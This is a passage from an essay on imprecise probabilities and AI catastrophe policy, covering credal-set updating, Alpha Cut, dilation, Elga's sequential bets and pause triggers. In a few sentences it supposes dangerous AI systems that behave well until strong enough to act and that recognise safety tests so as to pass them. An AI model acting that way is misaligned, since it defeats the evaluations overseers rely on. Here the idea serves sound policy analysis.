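On the example menu, the incident doesn't rule out any policy that was open before. For standards to be better than reporting at every probability in the range, the bottom would have to rise above 6.65%, which would take evidence about 71 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Ruling out everything except the pause would take evidence about 670 times as likely. Reassuring evidence could rule out a policy without being as strong. If it were 13.5 times as likely without a catastrophe, the top of the range would fall to 40%, which would rule out the pause. But the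 bottom would fall to 0.007%, below reporting's break-even probability, so maximality would permit doing nothing again.

Enough evidence brings the two ends of the range together as probabilities, though the ratio between their odds stays the same. After three independent incidents of the same strength, the range would be 50% to 99.99%. After six it would be 99.9% to almost 100%, but a legislature might not want to wait for six. Independence matters because if the same flaw in one company's software caused the first three incidents, the second and third would add little.

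Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem inertia. A range of 0 to 1 for a claim stays 0 to 1 after any evidence short of proof, which is one reason to keep the ends of a range away from 0 and 1. Peter Walley accepted inertia as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance, and thought that ranges close to 0 to 1 could still lead to reasonable conclusions.

Excluding 0 and 1 from a range doesn't guarantee that it will move with new evidence. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, point out that even a range of 10% to 90% won't move if the members at its ends don't respond to evidence. With AI, someone at 0.1% might regard every incident as an ordinary software fault that the company will fix. Someone at 90% might explain every year without incidents as a dangerous system behaving well until it is strong enough to act. If a credal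 set includes both views, neither incidents nor quiet years will narrow the range. A legislature that finds such views in its set should ask what would count as evidence against them, and has some reason to leave out any that nothing could count against.

### Dropping members that predicted badly

One remedy for inertia is to remove members that gave a low probability to what happened. Peden and colleagues examine a version called Alpha Cut, which Seamus Bradley has defended. It removes any member whose probability for the evidence is less than a fixed share α of the highest probability any member gave it, then revises the rest by Bayes' rule. Ordinary updating already drops members that gave the evidence zero probability, and Alpha Cut extends this to members that gave it a low one.

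In the example, a member that puts the risk of catastrophe at p gives the incident a probability of 0.5p + 0.05(1 − p). This is about 5% at the bottom of the range and 45.5% at the top. The result depends heavily on α:

| α | Lowest starting probability that survives | Range after the incident | E-admissible policies on the example menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% to 98.9% | Reporting, standards, pause |
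| 0.15 | 4.1% | 30% to 98.9% | Standards, pause |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 50% to 98.9% | Pause |
| 0.75 | 64.7% | 95% to 98.9% | Pause |

With α at 0.75, the value that Peden and colleagues tested, a single incident leaves the pause as the only option. If the year had passed without an incident, the same rule would have removed every member above 53%, and the range would have become 0.05% to 37%, which leaves only reporting and standards. A decision worth hundreds of units would therefore depend on whether one event happened by December. The sceptical member's 5% chance of an incident was not unreasonable, since events with a 5% chance happen often.

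Peden and colleagues raise a similar objection using coins. They start with a credal set in which the probability of heads ranges from 1% to 99%. After a single toss lands heads, Alpha Cut with α at 0.75 moves the range to 74%–99%, which already excludes a fair coin. Lowering α to about 0.5 would prevent this for a coin but not for a die, and for any α the problem returns in a lottery with enough tickets. The rule can also respond too slowly to later evidence. If the coin keeps landing heads, the bottom of the range rises only from 74.3% after four tosses to 74.8% after 293.

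Their most striking objection is that the rule can lead to a guaranteed loss. In one example, after three of the first four tosses land heads, the player can buy a ticket that pays 1 on heads, a ticket that pays 1 on tails, or both, each for 0.6. Alpha Cut gives heads a range of 74% to 98% and tails a range of 72% to 96%, so the player buys both tickets, pays 1.2 and is certain to receive 1. The loss arises because their version of the rule cuts the set separately for heads and for tails. A legislature could avoid it by cutting its set once, according to how well each member predicted the evidence. No remaining member could give both outcomes more than 60%, so they could not all rate both tickets worth buying. The legislature would still have to choose α. Bradley allows that the choice might depend on a person's taste for risk in forming beliefs, but a legislature would find that hard to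 defend to people who lose by the result.

### Letting members read the evidence differently

The ratio between the odds at the two ends of the range stays fixed only because every member of the credal set uses the same likelihood ratio. People who disagree about AI often disagree about what an incident would show, and a credal set can include that disagreement.

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% because she thinks AI systems will remain tools that never act against their operators. Her view implies that such an incident should almost never happen, so she might find it 100 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. Her probability then rises to 9.1%. A pessimist at 90% who thought the incident equally likely with or without a catastrophe stays at 90%. The range narrows to 9.1%–90%, which rules out reporting.

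But the likelihoods might go the other way. If the sceptic blames the incident on careless security and the pessimist thinks it 100 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if not, the range widens to 0.1%–99.9%. It widens by the same amount if the legislature pairs every starting probability with every likelihood ratio from 1 to 100, because the set then includes both of these views. Different likelihoods therefore help only when the legislature can say which likelihood goes with which starting probability, and why.

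Revising the range requires more work than asking for a probability of catastrophe. An analyst would have to ask each expert how likely particular events are if a catastrophe is coming and how likely they are if it isn't. The analyst would have to ask before any of the events happened, because afterwards both the sceptic and the pessimist would have a motive to say they had expected them.

### What slow learning costs

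Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024), in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, used a simulation to measure how much worse a decision-maker does with a wide credal set while still learning. Players bet on a coin without knowing its chance of heads, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. In each game, a player saw four tosses and could then bet on the next one. The computer chose a random price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, and the player could buy the ticket, take the other side, or abstain. Players remembered all earlier tosses, and each test lasted 1,000 games.

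One player started with a single probability distribution that treated every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The others had a credal set and used one of nine decision rules. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, their summary of the work, Radzvilas and colleagues report that the player with one distribution earned significantly more on average. It always did better when the coin was strongly biased. With other coins, some players with credal sets matched it, but none beat it. It was also better at avoiding overall losses, although people often argue for credal sets on grounds of caution. The players that sometimes abstained missed profitable early bets, so they had less to offset later losses.

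Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment with 1,000 tests for each coin in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (2024). The credal set's initial probabilities of heads ranged from 1% to 99%, and the priors at each end carried as much weight as about 100 earlier tosses. These are the average numbers of choices per 1,000 games when the coin landed heads 90% of the time. The first row shows the average choices of a player who knew the bias and would therefore buy the ticket whenever the price was below 0.9.

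| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the bias | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| One distribution | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Credal set, with three-quarters of the weight on the best case and a quarter on the worst | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Credal set, minimax regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| Credal set, Γ-maximin | 830 | 93 | 77 |

The difference arises because the credal set changes slowly. After 25 tosses with 24 heads, its range is 20% to 98.4%, while the player with one distribution gives heads about 93%. If the ticket costs 0.55, the player with one distribution buys it, the Γ-maximin player abstains, and a player that acts on the probability in its range closest to 50% bets on tails. Even after 880 tosses, the credal set's range would still be 10 percentage points wide.

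The follow-up also tested Dempster's rule, which section two applied to the opinions of experts. After the same 25 tosses, it gives a slightly narrower range, 20.6% to 97.6%, but the players that used it performed about as well as the others with credal sets. In the later experiment by Peden and colleagues, Alpha Cut made no significant difference either. A modified version, which uses Alpha Cut's range only for the side that has come up more often, did better with strongly biased coins and worse with the rest.

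Radzvilas and colleagues call this trade-off the ambiguity dilemma. A wider credal set represents ignorance better but makes less money. They don't think this is a reason to give up credal sets, and it matters less for AI catastrophe than for coins. A hundred tosses nearly reveal a coin's bias, so it is right to learn quickly from them, but nobody can watch a hundred civilisations develop AI. A player with a single distribution would also have done badly if it had started out firmly confident in the wrong bias, and a legislature can't tell in advance whether its own single distribution is like that. The results matter more for questions with repeated trials, such as how often a type of AI system disobeys instructions. For these, a legislature should not make the extreme members of its set as firm as if they were based on 100 observations that nobody has made.

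### Evidence that makes a range wider

New evidence can also widen a legislature's range of probabilities, whatever that evidence turns out to be. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. A test dilates the range for an event if, after every possible result, the lowest probability is lower than before and the highest is higher.

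Suppose a regulator knows that exactly 10% of AI systems of a certain type are dangerous, and that half of them pass a safety test. It doesn't know how passing relates to danger. Let x be the probability that a system is both dangerous and passes. Since only 10% are dangerous, x could be anything from 0 to 10%, and the credal set has one member for each value. Then

P(dangerous | pass) = x / 0.5 and P(dangerous | fail) = (0.1 − x) / 0.5.

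If x is 0, no system that passes is dangerous, and 20% of those that fail are. If x is 10%, the figures are reversed. Before the test, the regulator's probability that a given system is dangerous is exactly 10%. After the test, the regulator's range is 0 to 20%, whether the system passes or fails.

The regulator can get much narrower ranges if it knows that dangerous systems are no more likely to pass than safe ones. Then at most half of the dangerous systems pass, so x is at most 5%. The range is 0 to 10% after a pass and 10% to 20% after a fail. Neither result gives a single number, but dilation in Seidenfeld and Wasserman's sense no longer occurs, because a pass can't raise the probability of danger and a fail can't lower it.

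That assumption is modest for most tests. A car with bad brakes doesn't do better in a brake test than a car with good ones. But the assumption is doubtful for an AI model that can recognise a test, because a dangerous model could behave well only during the test. If dangerous models take more care over their answers than harmless ones do, they may even pass more often.

### White's painted coin

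The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows that imprecise credences are irrational. In his example, someone who knows whether a claim, X, is true chooses it because you know nothing about it. They write "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

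Before the toss, your probability for heads is 0.5, since the coin is fair. If you know nothing about X, your range for it might be 0 to 1. Once the coin lands with "X" facing up, it has landed heads if and only if X is true, so your probability for heads must equal your probability for X, and its range becomes 0 to 1. The range would also have become 0 to 1 if "not X" had landed facing up, because the coin would then have landed heads if and only if X was false.

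White finds it odd that you should lose your confidence that a fair coin is fair when you have learned nothing useful about the toss. His more formal objection uses the principle of Reflection, which says that your credence now should match the credence you expect to have later. You knew before the toss that your range for heads would be 0 to 1 whichever side landed up. Reflection therefore implies that your range should have been 0 to 1 already, which is absurd for a fair coin. Someone with precise credences avoids the problem. If she gives X a credence of 0.5, for example, she still gives heads 0.5 after the toss.

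James Joyce, whose urn of biased coins came up earlier, replied that the toss is relevant. If you were 90% sure of X, seeing "X" facing up should make you 90% sure of heads, as White would presumably agree. Seeing "X" leaves your credence in heads unchanged only if your credence in X is exactly 0.5, and somebody who knows nothing about X has no reason to settle on that figure. Each member of the credal set is updated correctly on the toss, and their probabilities for heads end up far apart because they started with different probabilities for X.

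Reflection is also less of a problem than it looks. For each member, the probabilities of heads after "X" and after "not X" average out to 0.5, which is what that member gave heads before. For example, a member that gives X a probability of 0.9 moves to 0.9 for heads if "X" lands facing up and to 0.1 if "not X" does. The range is 0 to 1 in both cases, but the credal sets differ, because each member gives heads the same probability as X in the first case and the same probability as not X in the second. White's argument works only if the two sets are the same state of mind, which is true only if a state of mind is nothing more than a range. The same holds for the regulator's test, where each member's probabilities of danger after a pass and after a fail average out to 10%.

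Later writers have defended dilation in other ways. Levi's comparison between a person and a group is probably the most intuitive defence. If ten people with different credences in X watched the coin land, they would leave with ten different credences in heads, and none of them would have made a mistake. Hart and Titelbaum suggested in 2015 that the oddity comes from learning that two claims are true or false together, which gives surprising results even for someone with a single credence. Gong and Meng argued in 2017 that dilation is a sign of a badly specified statistical problem. That seems right about the regulator's test, where the connection between passing and danger is unspecified.

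Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, defines a kind of deference that applies to credal sets, and proves that a person with a coherent credal set defers in this sense to the set she would have after learning more. He describes this as one way such a person values evidence. But it doesn't guarantee that learning more will lead her to better choices, and he accepts that with credal sets it may not.

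### Whether free evidence can make a decision worse

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with precise credences should never pay to avoid evidence that costs nothing. Suppose she will choose the option with the highest expected value after seeing the evidence. If e stands for each thing she might learn and a for each option, then

Σ P(e) × max E(a | e) ≥ max E(a),

where the sum runs over e and each maximum over a. The left side is what she can expect if she looks first, and the right side is what she can expect if she doesn't. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always look and then choose what she would have chosen anyway.

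Dilation interferes with this argument. Suppose the regulator can either apply the safety standards from the example menu to a new system or do nothing, and that a dangerous system would cause a catastrophe. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the standards are worth 400p − 20 units, so they are worth adopting when p is above 5%. Without the test, p is exactly 10%, and the regulator adopts the standards for a gain of 20 units. Whether the system passes or fails the test, p then ranges from 0 to 20%, and the standards are worth anything from −20 to 60 units.

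If the regulator uses Γ-maximin and measures value by net benefit, it does nothing whichever result it sees, because the standards then have a worst-case expected net benefit of −20, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Before the test, the standards had an expected net benefit of 20 units under every distribution in its credal set. Seeing the result of the free test therefore lowers the regulator's expected net benefit by 20 units under every distribution. Under the same rule, it would give up nearly 20 units to avoid seeing the result.

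Measuring total losses instead preserves the standards but creates the same problem in other cases. Suppose the only alternative to doing nothing is the partial slowdown, which is 34 units worse than doing nothing at a probability of 10%. After either test result, the worst case is a probability of 20%, where doing nothing has an expected loss of 200 units and the slowdown 178. The regulator therefore responds to free evidence by adopting an expensive policy that no member recommended before the test.

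Maximality has a milder version of the fault. Without the test, it requires the standards, because they are better than doing nothing at 10%. After either result, the range extends to both sides of 5%, so maximality permits both adopting the standards and doing nothing. A regulator that still adopts the standards loses nothing.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, think this difference matters. They accept that it seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, and also that rational people can have imprecise beliefs. They therefore prefer decision rules that merely permit a person to avoid free evidence over rules that require it. By that criterion, maximality is acceptable and Γ-maximin is not. Some will think the criterion too lenient, because a rule that permits a regulator to pay to avoid evidence permits a foolish choice. But under maximality the loss comes from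 what the regulator chooses after the test, and it can avoid that loss by sticking to the standards.

The regulator could also choose to adopt the standards only if the system fails. The value of this plan depends on x, the probability that a system is dangerous and passes:

| x | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail | Value of standards whatever the result | Value of standards only after a fail |
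|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20 | 30 |
| 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20 | −10 |

If dangerous systems are no more likely to pass than safe ones, x is at most 5%, so only the first three rows apply. After a fail, the risk is at least 10%, and the standards are worth adopting at every probability in the range. After a pass, the range is 0 to 10%, and the cautious regulator that measures net benefit will do nothing. It now ends up between 10 units worse off and 10 units better off than if it had ignored the test. Ruling out tests that favour dangerous systems therefore prevents dilation, but this regulator can still end up worse off by using the test.

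For that, the regulator needs to know that x is at most 2.5%, meaning that at least three-quarters of dangerous systems fail. Its range would then be 0 to 5% after a pass and 15% to 20% after a fail, and following the test would be at least as good as ignoring it on every member. Testers could look for evidence of this failure rate by building dangerous systems and counting how many the test catches, though the count would be misleading if those systems were worse at recognising a test than the ones the regulator worries about.

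## Planning decisions that follow one another

A legislature that adopts a policy this year will have to decide next year whether to keep it. Maximality excludes an option only if a single rival is better under every probability in the credal set, and it applies to each of these decisions separately. A series of choices that it permits can lead to a result that is worse than another available result, whatever the true risk is.

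### Two bets that gain $5 together

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). He imagines offering you two bets, one right after the other, on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. You know in advance that both are coming, you learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money. If you take both, you gain $5 for certain.

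Suppose your range for H is 0.1% to 90%. (Elga uses 10% to 80%.) If the probability of H is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars, so it is worth taking if p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, so it is worth taking if p is above 40%. Your range includes probabilities on both sides of each threshold, so maximality permits you to refuse A and then refuse B. If you refuse both, you get nothing, whereas accepting both would have guaranteed you $5.

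Someone with a precise credence can't make this mistake. She refuses A only if her credence in H is at least 60%, and B only if it is at most 40%, so she never refuses both. She may refuse one of them. If her credence is 90%, for example, she refuses A and takes only B, which is worth $12.50 to her.

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this situation would accept at least one bet. He admits he has no further argument for it, and asks readers to imagine someone who refuses both and to agree that she has made a mistake. He concludes that perfect rationality requires precise credences, though he allows that the same evidence might permit several different ones.

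The argument also matters outside betting. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, agrees with him and therefore sets aside DiGiovanni's unawareness argument, which depends on credal sets.

### Rules that would rule out refusing both

Elga then asks whether any rule for acting on a range could forbid refusing both bets without making the range pointless. He considers four and rejects them all.

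One option is to bet as if the midpoint of your range were your credence. Elga's range for a hypothesis H is 10% to 80%, so the midpoint is 45%, and a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to you. Elga objects that if your evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is strange for it to require you to value the ticket at exactly $45.

A second rule narrows your credal set when you act. When you refuse A, you drop every member on which A was worth taking. Your range for H becomes 60% to 90%, and bet B is worth at least $5 at every probability in that range. Elga's counterexample is someone who is unsure whether it will rain and could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. Under this rule, putting on the poncho should make her confident that it will rain, but her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

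You could also form a plan without changing your beliefs, so that refusing A commits you to taking B. Or you could say that each refusal is rational but the pair is not. Elga answers both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She considers B in two situations, one where she has already refused A and one where she was never offered it. Taking or refusing B has the same consequences in both, so he thinks rationality can't require her to take it in one and not in the other. A dislike of breaking plans would give her a reason to keep them, but she has no such dislike. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

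This is Elga's weakest objection. Some philosophers hold that a rational person should sometimes keep to a plan even when breaking it would serve her better at that moment, because people who keep their plans do better overall. Sally, for example, can end up $5 worse off for no reason if she ignores her earlier choices.

### Replies to Elga

Γ-maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value, avoids the mistake if you look ahead. Chandler proves this in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* by working backwards from the second bet. Suppose your probabilities range from 0.1% to 90%. If you refuse A, the worst-case expected value of B is about −$9.98, so you will refuse B too and end up with nothing. If you take A, adding B guarantees you $5, while A alone has a worst-case expected value of −$7.50, so you will add B. You therefore take A, because it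 leads to $5 instead of nothing.

Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made the same point independently. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepted that his criticism does not apply to this rule, but added that the rule has other odd results, including paying to avoid evidence, as described in the previous section. The rule also works here only for someone who looks ahead, because someone who applied it to each bet separately would refuse both.

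Even if you consider B when deciding about A, maximality and E-admissibility can permit refusing both bets, as Chandler also shows. Suppose you expect to be equally likely to take or refuse B, whatever you do about A. If your set includes a 90% probability for H, then at that probability refusing A is worth $6.25 on average and taking it is worth −$1.25, so both rules permit refusing A. They also permit refusing B when it is offered, because your set includes probabilities for H below 40%.

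Levi answers that you should treat choices you foresee as one decision. The statistician Peter Walley had worried about a similar pair of bets, which a person following the worst-case rule might refuse one after the other. Levi replies that if you expect both bets, you should consider them together and take both, and if you don't expect the second, you have nothing to worry about when deciding on the first. For Elga's bets, this gives four options. Taking only A is best if p is below 40%, taking both is best between 40% and 60%, and taking only B is best above 60%. Refusing both is always $5 worse than taking both, so even maximality excludes it.

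The difficulty with this answer is that the bets aren't offered together. When the first one arrives, you can decide only about A. Chandler points out that being able to bind yourself to a series of actions is sometimes convenient, but rationality can't require that ability. Levi's solution is therefore available only to someone who can decide on a plan and keep to it.

Other replies reject Elga's demand. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions about rationality are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets as long as it doesn't require it. They also argue that Elga's reasoning would imply that any two goods can be compared, which is too strong a conclusion. Roberts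 (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, thinks the argument fails if imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness, like that of words such as "tall".

Refusing both bets when you know both are coming does look like a mistake, and saying that a rule merely permits it doesn't much help someone who wants advice. But on Levi's combined menu, a credal set ranks taking both bets above refusing both, so the mistake comes from applying a rule to each step alone. Elga's example is therefore a good reason for people with credal sets to plan ahead, and a weaker reason for them to adopt a single probability.

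### Where Γ-maximin and maximality go wrong in sequences

Γ-maximin has a different problem with sequences, because it can recommend a plan and later require you to abandon it. Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that theories that give up independence, as Γ-maximin and the graded midpoint rule do, are incoherent over a series of choices. According to the *Editors note* introducing the replies to his article, he argued that Levi's theory avoids this incoherence by giving up a different requirement, that a person can compare every pair of options.

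Bradley's two tickets from the section on choosing one policy show how this can happen. Under Γ-maximin, you choose the second ticket when the choice is between the tickets alone, but the first when your ticket counts only if a fair coin lands tails and there is a separate prize on heads. Now suppose you choose only after the coin has landed tails. Before the toss, the best plan under the rule is to choose the first ticket, because that plan's worst-case value is £2 higher. After the toss, the rule requires you to choose the second.

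You can see this reversal coming, so before the toss you would pay almost £2 to have someone else commit you to the first ticket. Another person could get the same ticket without paying, by keeping to the plan.

E-admissibility never forces such a reversal. If a plan is best under some member of your credal set, then each step is still best under that member when you reach it, so you may always continue with the plan. But you may also switch to an action that is best under a different member, which is how Elga's problem arises. Peter Hammond used a very similar example in 1988 to criticise Levi's rule.

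Levi criticizes maximality for permitting options that are best at no probability, and the same criticism applies to sequences of choices. Suppose Elga offers you bet B only if you refuse A, so you can never hold both. Refusing both is then never the best plan, because taking A is better below 60% and taking B is better above 40%. E-admissibility excludes that plan, but maximality permits it because neither bet is better than nothing over the whole range. However, E-admissibility excludes refusing both only if you judge whole plans. If you decide on one bet at a time, E-admissibility permits you to refuse B after you have refused A.

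How serious these problems are depends partly on whether a foreseeable loss shows that someone is irrational. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* rejects Hammond's argument for ordinary expected value and makes a related one based on sure losses, but acknowledges that some people deny that sure losses matter. It is harder for a government to deny this, because its citizens bear the loss.

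### A pause that a government starts and then abandons

Suppose a government with a range of 0.1% to 90% adopts the long pause from the example menu. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit this. The government pays 90 units, half the cost, and reconsiders before the pause has had any effect. It has learned nothing new about the risk.

The 90 units already spent can't be recovered, so only future costs and benefits matter. Finishing the pause would cost another 90 and remove 80% of the loss, while switching to incident reporting would cost 0.05 and remove 10%. Finishing is better if p is above 89.95/700, or 12.85%. Since the range includes probabilities on both sides of this threshold, the government is permitted to switch. E-admissibility also permits switching, because below 6.65% reporting is better than both finishing the pause and switching to safety standards.

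The table compares complete plans, counting all the money spent:

| Plan | Total cost | Share of loss removed | Expected net benefit at p = 0.1% | At p = 10% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting from the start | 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 | 9.95 | 89.95 |
| Standards from the start | 20 | 40% | −19.6 | 20 | 340 |
| Pause, completed | 180 | 80% | −179.2 | −100 | 540 |
| Pause, abandoned for reporting | 90.05 | 10% | −89.95 | −80.05 | −0.05 |
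| Pause, abandoned for standards | 110 | 40% | −109.6 | −70 | 250 |

Abandoning the pause and switching to reporting is 90 units worse than reporting from the start, at every probability. Throughout the range, it is even worse than doing nothing, though the difference is tiny at 90%.

A government with a single credence would not do this without new evidence. It would start the pause only if it put the risk above 40%, where the pause is better than standards. After paying half the cost, it would finish unless its credence had fallen below 17.5%. The remaining half costs less than the whole did, so a lower probability is enough to justify finishing, and doing so is not the sunk-cost fallacy.

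New evidence can justify changing course. If tests showed halfway through that the pause was only moving development abroad, abandoning it could be right, even though the total would look bad in hindsight. It is a mistake to change course only because the government now happens to follow a different member of the credal set.

### Keeping a government consistent when it may change hands

The most direct remedy is to choose a whole plan and keep to it. Among the plans in the table, maximality excludes both abandoned pauses, since the same policy from the start costs 90 units less. The remaining plans should specify what the government will do if evidence arrives. Otherwise it will have to either ignore the evidence or break the plan. But one legislature generally can't stop the next from repealing its laws. A government can make repeal harder, for example by signing a treaty or long contracts,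 but that also makes a bad plan harder to correct.

Another remedy is to let past choices limit later ones. A government could refuse to take any step that would complete a plan worse than another it could have followed. Having started the pause, it could not switch to reporting or standards unless new evidence justified it. Each government would have to keep a record of what its predecessors chose and why, and treat their spending as its own. Elga would object that the future consequences are the same whoever paid the first 90 units. This objection has some force when a new government takes over. Suppose its range is 0.1% to 5%, because it reads the same evidence differently. Reporting is then better than finishing the pause at every probability it considers reasonable, and it seems to have little reason to continue just to be consistent with its predecessor.

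A government can instead settle on one member of its credal set for a series of decisions. For example, it could announce that it will plan AI policy as if the risk were 45% and revise that figure by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Elga's objection to the midpoint rule doesn't apply, because the government isn't claiming that the evidence requires 45%. His rain poncho example doesn't apply either, because the government's beliefs stay the same. Governments already use conventional figures, such as the value of a statistical life, to keep their decisions consistent.

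Because the threshold for starting the pause is 40% and the threshold for finishing it is 17.5%, the working figure could fall from 45% to 20% without making the government abandon the pause. A successor government would know which figure to challenge, but it could also immediately replace 45% with 5%. A working figure therefore keeps one government's decisions consistent, but the next government's decisions will be consistent with them only if it accepts the figure.

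Since none of these remedies can bind a successor completely, a government should include the risk of reversal when it first decides. Let r be the chance that a successor abandons the pause halfway for reporting. The pause's expected net benefit is then

(1 − r)(800p − 180) + r(100p − 90.05).

Standards are worth 400p − 20, assuming a successor would keep them. At a probability of 45%, the pause is better than standards only if r, the chance that it is abandoned, is below about 9%. At 90%, r still has to be below 37%. If r is higher than 37% for every member of the credal set, standards are better across the whole range, and maximality rules out the pause. Broad support in several parties may therefore make a pause worth choosing when it would not be if passed by one vote.

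### Starting with steps that are cheap to undo

Switching from a pause to reporting wastes 90 units, while switching from reporting to a pause wastes only 0.05, provided that the delay has not made the pause less effective. A government that can't choose between the permitted policies therefore has some reason to begin with the one that would waste least if it changed its mind.

The condition about delay matters more as the risk rises. If waiting a year meant that a pause removed 70% of the loss instead of 80%, the wait would add 0.1 units of expected loss at a risk of 0.1% and 90 units at a risk of 90%. Waiting can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall every copy of an AI model once a company has published it for anyone to download. A member whose estimate is near the top of the range can reasonably object that, by starting with reporting, a government gives up an option instead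 of preserving one.

A government can sometimes pay to preserve an option, for example by training inspectors and passing a law that allows a pause, without starting one. Under any one probability distribution in the credal set, the option is worth its price if the chance that the government will use it, multiplied by the expected gain when it does, is more than the price. The option is worth its price for the whole set only if this is true under every distribution.

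The value of giving a government the power to pause AI development depends on what the government will actually do with it. Someone with a single credence never expects to be worse off for having an extra option she can ignore. Someone with a credal set might later use the option because of a probability in her range that she wouldn't act on today. Judged by the lowest probabilities of catastrophe in the range, giving a government the power to pause may therefore be a mistake, even if creating the power has no other downside.

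### Fixing a trigger in advance

A trigger removes this doubt by specifying in advance which event will lead to which action. Suppose a government adopts reporting now and will switch to standards or a pause if a certain warning event happens. The event has a 50% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming. If none is coming, it has a chance of either 5%, like the incident in the previous section, or 0.05%. Assume generously that the policy still removes its full share of the loss when it starts after the event. The table shows what the trigger adds to reporting alone, before the cost of keeping the response ready:

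| Chance of a false alarm | Response | Break-even probability | Value added at p = 0.1% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Standards | 0.71% | −0.86 | 125.9 |
| 5% | Long pause | 3.35% | −8.73 | 233.1 |
| 0.05% | Standards | 0.007% | 0.13 | 126.0 |
| 0.05% | Long pause | 0.035% | 0.17 | 234.0 |

With the weaker signal, pausing after the event is better than reporting alone only if p is above 3.35%. That threshold is far below the 25.7% needed to justify pausing immediately instead of reporting, but still within the range. At the bottom of the range, almost every alarm would be false, so the option would not be worth buying at any price.

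With the stronger signal, the trigger adds at least 0.17 units for every probability in the range. The government should therefore accept a loss of up to 0.17 units to keep a pause ready, over three times the loss from reporting. If the loss is smaller than that, maximality excludes reporting alone, but it doesn't exclude an immediate pause. Pausing immediately is better than waiting for the event if p is above about 41%, because half of the catastrophes would come without warning.

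If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, a triggered pause is better than reporting only if the triggering event is at least about 346 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when none is. Few single events would meet that standard, and it would be hard to show that one did. A government could instead require three independent incidents of the weaker kind, which together would be 1,000 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if none were. But all three would happen in only an eighth of the cases where a catastrophe was coming, so the trigger would add about 0.04 units at the bottom of the range and 58.5 at the top. A trigger strict enough for the sceptical members therefore loses most of the benefit the worried members wanted from it.

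Under Anthropic's safety policy in May 2025, the trigger for stricter security and limits on use was a model's ability to substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it said it had not established that the model had reached this threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It applied the stricter measures as a precaution.

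Acting when a danger can't be ruled out means responding to the top of a range, while waiting for proof of danger means responding to the bottom. Responding to the top is sensible for measures that a company can loosen after more tests, because a false alarm does little harm. It would work badly for a long pause. A government whose range for catastrophe reaches 90% can't rule catastrophe out today, so it would have to pause now and stay paused through years of reassuring evidence. Waiting for proof has the opposite problem, because even three independent incidents like the one in the previous section would raise the bottom of the range only to 50%.

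A company can rewrite its own policy, and a new legislature can repeal a law that contains a trigger, but a trigger still changes when the decision is made. If a pause needs a new vote after an incident, each side can interpret the incident to suit its existing view. If the law starts the pause automatically, opponents have to win a repeal vote. They can try before the event, when nobody knows whether it will happen, or afterwards, when they must explain why the warning that everyone agreed on doesn't count. The law also has to say who decides whether the event has happened, and that should not be the companies that would have to stop work or ministers who campaigned against the pause.
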